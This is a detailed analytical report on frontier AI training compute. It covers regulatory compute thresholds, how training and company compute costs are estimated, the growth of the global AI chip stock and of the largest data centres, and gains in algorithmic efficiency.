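The 5× trend describes the models that use the most compute, which are often not the most capable. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that most of the leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Forecasters can use the trend to estimate how large the biggest training runs will be, though there is some doubt about the last two years. It is a poor guide to how much compute the best model of a given year will have used.

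### The thresholds in law

Regulators use training compute because a developer can calculate it before training a model, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold.

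California set its threshold ten times higher. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

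Both laws count operations beyond those used in pre-training. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the preamble to the EU law also mentions generating synthetic data. A model can therefore exceed a legal threshold even if the estimate for its main training run is below it.

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. It called only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, and for eight models it gave no figure. It included OpenAI's o3, for example, because OpenAI had probably built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o and had enough chips for a run of that size. The number of models above the threshold must be higher now, because developers have since released many larger models.

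Far fewer models are known to exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list had two with central estimates above it, Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra bring the total to four. GPT-4.5 may be a fifth. Epoch AI first inferred 6.4 × 10^25 from the model's benchmark scores, but later guessed that the run cost about two fifths as much as Grok 4's, which would suggest roughly 2 × 10^26. Nesov's guesses about Anthropic would add a few more, and Google's largest models may also exceed the threshold.

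Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026 and around 30 by the start of 2027, rising to more than 200 by 2030. For 2027, its conservative scenario gave about ten and its aggressive scenario about 80. The public evidence is closest to the conservative scenario. Part of the shortfall may be missing data, because the projection covered only notable models whose compute Epoch AI could estimate, and developers have become more secretive. But Anthropic's disclosure suggests that part of the shortfall is real. The projection assumed that the compute used in the largest runs would keep growing by 4.6× a year and that other models would trail them by the usual margin, but Anthropic, a leading developer, kept most of its models at or below 10^26.

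Those models would not count as frontier models under California's definition, even if they were the most capable in the world when Anthropic released them. The law would still cover Anthropic if any of its models exceeded the threshold. backslashN is more worried about proposed international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, because a dangerous model may take less compute to build than their designers assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require. He supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the training methods found since then are about three times as efficient. A developer with those methods could then build an equally capable model with 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold.

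## What does it cost to train a frontier model?

Published figures for the cost of training an AI model run from a few million dollars to many billions. Much of that range comes from the phrase "training cost", which people use for at least four different things:

| Term | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Rental cost | The chip-hours in the final training run, at the price a cloud company would charge for them |
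| Ownership cost | The same run, charged with electricity and a share of the price of the developer's own hardware |
| Research compute | All the computing a developer pays for in research and development, including experiments and failed runs |
| Programme cost | Research compute plus salaries and the other expenses of developing models |

Rental and ownership costs are calculated for a single model. They show roughly what someone who already knew how to do the training run would spend to repeat it. Research compute and programme cost cover a whole company over a period, and are closer to what a new competitor would have to spend. Splitting them between models is somewhat arbitrary, because one experiment can influence several models.

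### One run, priced two ways

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B cost $62 million.

That rent is realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and estimates that the company's capacity grew that year from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Dividing that spending by the average of the two capacity figures and by the hours in a year gives about $1.75 per H100-equivalent per hour.

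For the ownership cost, suppose that each chip costs $45,000, including its share of the servers, networking and building, and that the developer writes this off over four years, or about 35,000 hours. The hardware then costs $1.28 an hour. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds 11 cents. The choice of lifetime matters far more than the electricity:

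| Years over which the developer writes off the hardware | Cost per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.68 | $83 million |
| 4 | $1.40 | $43 million |
| 6 | $0.97 | $30 million |

Over four years, owning chips is about 30% cheaper than renting them, partly because the rent also covers the cloud company's profit and the hours when nobody rents its chips. But an owner has to pay up front. At $45,000 each, the 16,384 chips in Meta's cluster would cost about $740 million, and this run would use up only about 5% of that.

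Chip rents also change with the market. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% that year. After that increase, renting chips for the same run would cost $80 million.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The best-known training cost is $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, which is based on the cost of renting the chips. In its technical report on the model, published in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

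The figure is credible for the costs it includes. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the chips would have had to run at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed, which is normal. Llama 3.1 405B took between 11 and 12 times as many operations and cost 11 times as much at the same rental price. DeepSeek's run was cheap mainly because it used so few operations, and the model is impressively good for a run of that size.

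DeepSeek said in the same report that it had left out its earlier research and its experiments on the model's design and data. It also left out salaries. Post-training accounts for 5,000 of the chip-hours, or about $10,000, although DeepSeek used another of its own models to write some of the training data. The company's cluster of 2,048 chips would cost about $92 million at the price assumed above for Meta.

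DeepSeek hasn't published its total research spending, but two other Chinese developers had to disclose theirs to go public in January 2026. Epoch AI found in their listing documents that Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months. Those sums are 33 and 25 times DeepSeek's figure. They covered work on more than one model, and DeepSeek may be thriftier, but they give a better idea of what it costs to run a company that can train such models.

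### Why cost grows more slowly than operations

Cottier and Rahman's *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (2024) gives that doubling time for the largest models, equivalent to growth of 2.8× a year. Epoch AI's dashboard of 5 November 2026 shows training costs growing 3.5× a year, which doubles them every 6.6 months. Over three years, costs would grow 23-fold at the older rate and 43-fold at the newer one.

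The revision is only weak evidence that spending has sped up. The new rate is about 24% higher than the old one. That difference is similar to the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of growth in training compute, where the central value, 5× a year, is 25% above the bottom of the interval. Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so both cost trends are modelled from estimates of compute and hardware prices.

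Costs grow more slowly than operations because each dollar buys more operations every year:

growth in cost = growth in operations / growth in operations per dollar

Operations are growing 5× a year and costs 3.5×, so operations per dollar must be growing about 1.43× a year. That is close to Epoch AI's finding that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year since 2023. An older estimate was 1.35×. Dividing 5 by these two rates gives cost growth of 3.4× and 3.7× a year, respectively.

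Longer training runs reduce how much hardware a developer needs at once, but they don't reduce the cost per operation, because a run that lasts twice as long uses twice as many chip-hours. If costs grow 3.5× a year and runs get about 1.5× longer each year, the value of the hardware in use at any moment has to grow 2.3× a year. If runs stop getting longer at around nine months, as Epoch AI expects, that value would have to grow 3.5× a year for costs to keep growing at the same rate.

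### What the companies spend on computing

Much better evidence on spending became available on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). US regulators don't vouch for the numbers in a prospectus, but a company can be sued if the numbers are misleading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the spending totals for the first half of 2025 and of 2026. An amended version of the prospectus in November added the third quarter, and Sacra, an investment research firm, gives that quarter's total as $9.863 billion.

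| Company and period | Spending on computing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $433 million | Disclosed, probably audited |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | Disclosed, unaudited |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Disclosed, unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $9.86 billion | Disclosed, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16 billion | Reported by the press |
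| OpenAI, 2026 | About $50 billion | Projected by the company |

The 2023 figure comes from *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). It is probably audited, because a company of Anthropic's size normally has to include three years of audited results in a US prospectus. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 comes to $39.5 billion on an annual basis, which is 91 times the 2023 figure. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over three years apart, so spending grew about 4.2× a year, close to the article's 4×. The article puts OpenAI's growth at 3× a year.

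Growth looks much faster than that in the latest quarter. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), so its spending rose by about 76% in three months. At that pace, it would grow almost tenfold in a year.

But part of the increase came from higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill went on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. Anthropic didn't state the premium there, but if it was 50%, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the whole bill would have been about $8.2 billion. Anyone estimating how much computing a company does from its spending has to allow for such price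 differences.

OpenAI's figures are less direct. Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. That plan may already be out of date. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, and that the company expected to burn about 80% more cash than in an earlier projection. Cash burn is what a company pays out minus what it takes in, so it doesn't measure compute, but higher compute spending is a likely cause of the increase.

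OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked in 2026, lend some support to the $16 billion figure for 2025. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* found that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for "cost of revenue", the direct cost of providing its products, for a total of $16.6 billion. The match isn't exact, since OpenAI also rented computing from other suppliers and some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for other things.

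Figures for planned future spending are much larger. Anthropic's commitments came to about $895 billion by November, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised its long-term target by more than 40% between February and July. Neither figure is comparable with a year's spending, because some of Anthropic's contracts run for as long as 20 years, and a target in an investor presentation doesn't oblige OpenAI to buy anything.

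### Experiments, final runs and users

A company's total computing bill includes serving its users, so it is not a training cost under any of the four definitions. Epoch AI has divided the 2025 expenses of three developers:

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, nine months | Z.ai, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing to serve users | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
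| Staff | Included in "other" | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | $2.9 billion (30%) | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The two Chinese columns are based on listing documents. Anthropic's column is less reliable because it is based on The Information's account of the company's "optimistic" projections in December 2025. Epoch AI took the $4.1 billion for training from that account but inferred the cost of serving users. The reported gross margin was 40%, so serving users would have cost the other 60% of the $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion.

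Anthropic's later filing makes the sum of the two plausible. If the company spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, including $2.3 billion in the first half, it spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, or about $2.2 billion a quarter. That falls between the average of $1.2 billion a quarter in the first half of 2025 and the $3.3 billion it spent in the first quarter of 2026.

Research took 60% of Anthropic's computing budget, 79% of MiniMax's and 95% of Z.ai's. We would expect this order from their revenue, because a developer has to pay for research before it has any customers, while the cost of serving users grows with their number. Z.ai earned only $27 million in those six months.

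OpenAI's accounts suggest a division similar to Anthropic's, with 64% of those two payments to Microsoft going to research. Where's Your Ed At says the research payments were most likely for training models, but they probably covered experiments too. Sacra estimates that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion running its models in 2025, which would be about half of a $16 billion bill. Sacra's figure is more than the company's entire cost of revenue, which the technology news site TechSpot gives as $7.5 billion, possibly because companies can record the computing for free users under another heading, such as marketing. Together, the 64% share and Sacra's estimate put research at between half and two thirds of OpenAI's computing budget.

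The total is much larger once staff and other expenses are included. OpenAI's research and development expenses rose from $7.8 billion in 2024 to $19.2 billion in 2025, so the payments to Microsoft were only 55% of its programme cost. OpenAI spent $34 billion in total in 2025, against $13 billion in revenue, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026).

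Anthropic's prospectus is of limited help on this question because its "compute and infrastructure" expense covers more than serving customers. Anthropic tracks the ratio of its revenue to its compute spending, which fell from about 2.1 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.7 in the third, partly because of the expensive short-term contracts. The ratio isn't a profit margin on serving users, and it doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on research.

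None of these figures separates final training runs from experiments, but a rough calculation can estimate the cost of a final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, training Llama 3.1 405B cost about $1.60 per 10^18 operations. If operations per dollar grew 1.43× a year, the price was about 74 cents when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over two years later. Astra's estimated 9 × 10^26 to 10^27 operations would have cost around $700 million, or $900 million with the 30% rise in GPU rents. Either figure is less than 2% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

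Estimating from chip counts instead of prices gives a similar answer. OpenAI's 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, and the run would have occupied them for three to five months. If the company's capacity grew fourfold in 2026, as in the previous two years, it averaged around four million H100-equivalents, and the run would have used 1–3% of the company's computing power that year.

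For most of Anthropic's 2026 models, the share is even smaller. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the most Anthropic says it used for any of them, would cost about $75 million at the same price, or less than 1% of its third-quarter computing bill. Both companies train several models a year, and their largest may cost much more. But even ten runs the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take less than a fifth of OpenAI's planned budget. OpenAI could afford a much larger final run if it ran fewer experiments or served fewer users.

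## How much AI computing hardware exists, and how fast is it growing?

The world's supply of AI chips limits how much computing AI developers can do in total. Chip companies rarely publish how many they sell. The main public estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. These companies account for most of the world's AI computing capacity.

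### From revenue to chips

Nvidia is the largest seller, and it reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Its executives usually also indicate how much came from each generation of chips. Epoch AI collects prices from press reports and analysts, and then calculates:

chips sold = revenue from a type of chip / average price

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Epoch AI puts the average price of the main Blackwell chip at between $33,000 and $42,000, so Nvidia sold between 262,000 and 333,000 of them. Each has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they amount to 660,000 to 840,000 H100-equivalents (H100e).

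Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on this method. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped four million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and three million Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. The two errors partly cancel out, so the total in H100e is only about 7% too low.

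The evidence for the other companies is weaker. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from what Broadcom has said about its own revenue, and the price per chip from the production cost plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on analysts' estimates. It is least confident about Amazon, although the size of Amazon's data centres sets a minimum for the estimate. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

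### What an H100-equivalent hides

Epoch AI converts chips into H100e by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. One Google TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100e, and one of Nvidia's older A100 chips counts as 0.32.

The choice of number format usually makes little difference. For example, a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

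H100e's omission of memory and networking matters more, because a higher peak speed doesn't help a chip that is waiting for data. Nvidia's H200 has 76% more memory than the H100, but each counts as one H100e. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year on that index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. H100e can therefore greatly understate growth in the useful work that chips can do.

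### Twenty million sold, but fewer running

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s (H100e), according to Epoch AI. Some sources still cite Epoch AI's January 2026 figure of 15 million, which was published before it had complete sales data for the fourth quarter.

Not all of these chips were running, because buyers need time to install them. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Nvidia may also record a sale when a server maker buys the chips, well before they reach a data centre. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if the delay between recorded sale and use averages one quarter, or about 12 million if it averages two.

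Epoch AI also looks for data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. By the end of March 2026 it had found sites with 5.2 million H100e in operation, equal to about a quarter of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. This independently confirms that share of the stock, but the estimate for the rest depends on the sales figures. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

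If sales have grown 2.5× a year since the end of 2025, companies had sold roughly 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026 and will have sold about 50 million by the end of the year. These totals are extrapolations, but one recent figure fits them. Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*), 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for Google's TPUs a year earlier. The same comparison for the second quarter gives only 1.6×, so a single supplier's quarterly sales are weak evidence of the trend.

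### How the start date changes the growth rate

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1× and a doubling time of seven months. In October it published a new estimate of 2.5× a year since 2024, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Over five years, the older rate would multiply the amount sold each quarter by about 390 and the newer one by about 98.

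Growth didn't suddenly slow between January and October. The older estimate included 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Nvidia's sales show how much the starting point matters. In Epoch AI's January data they barely grew during 2022, from 71,000 H100e in the second quarter to 77,000 in the fourth. By the third quarter of 2025 they had reached 2.37 million. Comparing that quarter with three different starting points gives three growth rates:

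| Starting quarter | H100e sold by Nvidia | Growth per year to the third quarter of 2025 | Doubling time | Growth over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 | 71,000 | 2.9× | 7.7 months | 220× |
| First quarter of 2023 | 92,000 | 3.7× | 6.4 months | 670× |
| First quarter of 2024 | 571,000 | 2.6× | 8.8 months | 115× |

Estimated growth is fastest if the trend starts just before the surge and slowest if it starts just after. Regardless of the result, 2024 is a good year to start because Epoch AI's data on Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin then. An earlier start would count the addition of these companies to the data as growth, although Epoch AI thinks this effect is small. The rate since 2024 is also a better guide to the near future, because a sixfold increase in a year is much harder to repeat now that sales are so large.

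### More money and better chips

The growth in computing power sold has two parts:

growth in computing power = growth in spending on chips × growth in performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. Dividing the 2.5× annual growth in computing power by 1.49 gives growth in spending of about 1.7× a year. That is fairly close to Epoch AI's spending data, which show purchases of AI chips rising from $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or about 1.8× a year. All of these figures rely on the same prices and sales estimates, so the spending data aren't an independent check.

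Better evidence comes from capital expenditure (capex), the money that companies spend on long-lived assets, which they have to disclose. In February 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Cloud earnings bring capex clarity, concern and confusion* reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than $615 billion that year, about 70% more than in 2025. They have since raised their plans to as much as $740 billion, adding up the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). That would be about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for 2025 in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). Capex also pays for buildings, ordinary servers and Amazon's warehouses, so its growth is only a rough guide to growth in spending on AI chips.

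Performance per dollar improves in bursts. It rose only about 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Between generations, the computing power sold can grow only slightly faster than spending. If it grew 1.7× a year, it would double in about 16 months instead of nine. This makes the possible slowdown in Epoch AI's latest data hard to interpret. Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but Epoch AI had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

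The estimate also depends on each company's market share. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, but Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their suppliers. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. If Google's share grows, average performance per dollar will rise even if no chip improves.

### The largest sites

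The largest single data centre matters because it is easier to train a model in one place than across several. Since August 2024 the record has doubled about every seven months, which is growth of 3.3× a year:

| Date | Largest known site | Owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 200,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 470,000 |
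| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1.5 million |
| January 2028 (expected) | Hyperion | Meta | 3.7 million |

The trend is based on only ten records up to May 2026, each with an uncertain date and size. When Epoch AI varied the data at random to reflect that uncertainty, most growth rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1× a year. The record therefore isn't clearly growing faster than total chip sales.

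Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years. It counts from when satellite images or permits show work on the land until the site's total power reaches one gigawatt. It often has to infer that power from the site's cooling equipment, and the estimate can be off by a factor of two.

The long build time makes the next two years easier to predict. A company that wants a new gigawatt site by the end of 2028 has to start construction around the end of 2026, and satellites can see that construction. Epoch AI expects, based on the sites it knows of, that no data centre will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. On the current trend, the largest data centre would have about 5.3 million H100e in January 2028, so Hyperion would be about four months behind the trend, well within the margin of error.

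Build times may also slow growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that developers once needed to rent only a few chips, but now have to wait for new data centres and chip factories to be built. The longer the wait, the more money a company has to commit before it knows whether its previous expansion paid off.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to a number of chips

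OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so its accounts don't show how many it uses. But it has disclosed how much power its data centres can draw: 0.2 GW in December 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW in December 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures to H100e.

An A100 needs about 930 watts, an H100 about 1,450 and a Blackwell chip about 2,090, including each chip's share of the power for the server and other computing equipment. Per H100-equivalent (H100e) of computing power, the A100 needs about 2,900 watts, the H100 1,450 and Blackwell 830.

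The second step is to work out which chips OpenAI added each year. Epoch AI assumes that they matched what Nvidia was selling shortly before. A simplified version, with round numbers for the mix of chips, comes very close to Epoch AI's results:

| Period | Power added | Assumed share of the added power | H100e added | Total | Epoch AI's estimate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2023 | 200 MW | Half A100, half H100 | 103,000 | 103,000 | 103,000 |
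| 2024 | 400 MW | All H100 | 275,000 | 378,000 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1,300 MW | 30% H100, 70% Blackwell | 1.37 million | 1.75 million | 1.74 million |

OpenAI's power capacity grew 9.5× in two years, but its computing power grew about 17× because newer chips do more work per watt. The mix of chips is therefore a large source of error. If everything OpenAI added in 2025 had been H100s, the total would be about 1.27 million.

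OpenAI's figures may also include cooling and other losses, in which case it had fewer chips, but Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they cover only computing equipment. Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e.

As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing by typical rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the estimate based on power, and 506,000 for the end of 2024, about 30% higher than the estimate based on power. OpenAI's computing capacity therefore grew 4.5× in 2025 according to the power estimates, but 3.2× according to the spending estimates.

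### How long can the leaders outgrow everyone else?

In May 2026 Epoch AI's Josh You argued that OpenAI and Anthropic can expand faster than the world's stock of AI chips only until they use most of it. In his example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple what they use every year, while the world total triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

Their share doubles in about two and a half years, reaches 84% after five, and would reach 100% after 5.6. From then on, they could grow no faster than the industry.

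Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published estimates in September that make it possible to check the starting point:

| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
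| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | Not given | 38% |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18%, or 24% if only 12 million H100e were running, so You's figure of 20% is reasonable. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, openly available models, and systems that choose what people see on social media. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are especially uncertain because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes, and Google rents many out.

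It is less certain that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power is growing much faster than the industry's. Anthropic's appears to have grown 5.7× in 2025, from 209,000 H100e. But Epoch AI estimated the earlier figure from Anthropic's spending and the later one mainly from a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing grew only 2.7× that year. The spending-based estimate for OpenAI implies growth close to the industry's 3×.

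The world's growth rate matters just as much. You assumed that the stock would keep tripling each year, but if chip sales grow 2.5× a year, growth in the stock will tend towards 2.5× too. This brings the limit much closer, as it would if all five developers were expanding at the same pace:

| Developers growing 4× a year | Years until they use everything, if the world's stock grows 3× | If it grows 2.5× |
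|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from 20% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| All five, starting from 38% | 3.4 | 2.1 |

Forecasts for 2026 fit the faster timetable. Outside forecasts cited by You say that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. If all the new capacity used Blackwell chips, the two companies would together have about 12 million H100e. That would be around 30% of the world's running chips, assuming sales grew 2.5× and installation took three months. To reach that share, they would need about 40% of all the chips that came into service during the year.

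Growth would slow before the share reached 100%, because other companies won't give up all their chips. To keep growing 4× a year after that, the leaders would need the whole industry to grow 4× a year. With performance per dollar improving 1.49× a year, spending would have to rise 2.7× a year. AI capex could be about $1 trillion in 2027, You suggests, and at that rate it would be more than $7 trillion in 2029, or about 7% of the world's current economic output. He thinks this would be possible only if AI were already dramatically speeding up economic growth. Funding is also getting harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capex at the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so further increases would have to come from savings, borrowing or new investors.

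In You's view, progress probably won't stop when the headroom runs out. Even with constant spending, companies would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving. Training runs could also grow faster than the total supply of computing power for some time, because developers use at most a few per cent of their computing power for a single final run and could give the next one a larger share.

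## How much more does each operation achieve than it used to?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, by improving the network's design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters and the text it learns from. Algorithmic efficiency measures the combined effect of these changes by how much compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If reaching a certain test score took 9 × 10^25 FLOP last year and takes 3 × 10^25 this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

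Forecasters multiply this gain by the growth in physical compute to get the growth in effective compute:

growth in effective compute = growth in physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later it trains another with five times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient. The second run takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but training an equally good model with the old methods would have taken 1.5 × 10^26, so effective compute has grown 15×. At these rates, effective compute doubles about every three months and physical compute about every five.

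The 5× in this example is close to Epoch AI's estimate for frontier training runs. The 3× is a common estimate for efficiency, but it is much less certain.

### Comparing published models

One way to estimate efficiency is to collect many published models and fit an equation that separates the effect of compute from the effect of time. A simple version is:

score = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + c × year

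Here b is the number of points a model gains from ten times as much compute, and c is the number it gains from being a year newer with the same compute. A year of better methods therefore adds as many points as multiplying compute by 10^(c/b). If tenfold compute adds 10 points and a year adds 4, efficiency is multiplied by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, each year.

In the best-known estimate of this kind, from 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute required for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7× a year (cited in Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains of 6.3× to 1.8× a year. Over five years, efficiency would increase 18-fold at the slowest rate in that range and about 10,000-fold at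 the fastest.

The interval is so wide partly because newer models usually also use more compute. To separate the effects of age and compute, an analyst needs large old models and small new ones, but there are few large old ones.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 estimate with two similar ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about 4× a year, and an analysis of the prices of open models gave about 3×. The three figures imply halving times of about 8, 6 and 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first is about training compute, the second is an executive's guess, and the third is about the cost of running models.

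### Retraining old designs

Researchers can also test an improvement directly by training one model with it and one without, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same result. They then know exactly how much compute and which data went into each model. But they can test only published methods, and usually only in small training runs.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues did this in 2025 for designs from 2012 to 2023 and extrapolated the results to frontier-sized runs. According to Tadepalli, they could account for a total gain of 6,930×, or about 2.2× a year, which is a little below the 2024 estimate. But 2,700× of it came from changes that help more in larger runs. Dividing 6,930 by 2,700 gives the gain that doesn't depend on scale, which is only about 2.6× over 11 years, or 1.09× a year.

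Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the difference with hypothetical numbers. Using a mixture of experts might save 10% of the compute in a training run of 10^20 FLOP but 75% in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A company that adopted the method early and then moved to larger training runs would see its efficiency gain grow without inventing anything else.

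The two factors in the formula for effective compute are therefore not independent. If physical compute grew more slowly, some of the efficiency gains would arrive more slowly too. Forecasters who expect compute to keep growing as before can largely ignore this, because the past efficiency trend already includes the effect of larger runs. But it matters a lot for estimating how fast AI would improve if compute stopped growing.

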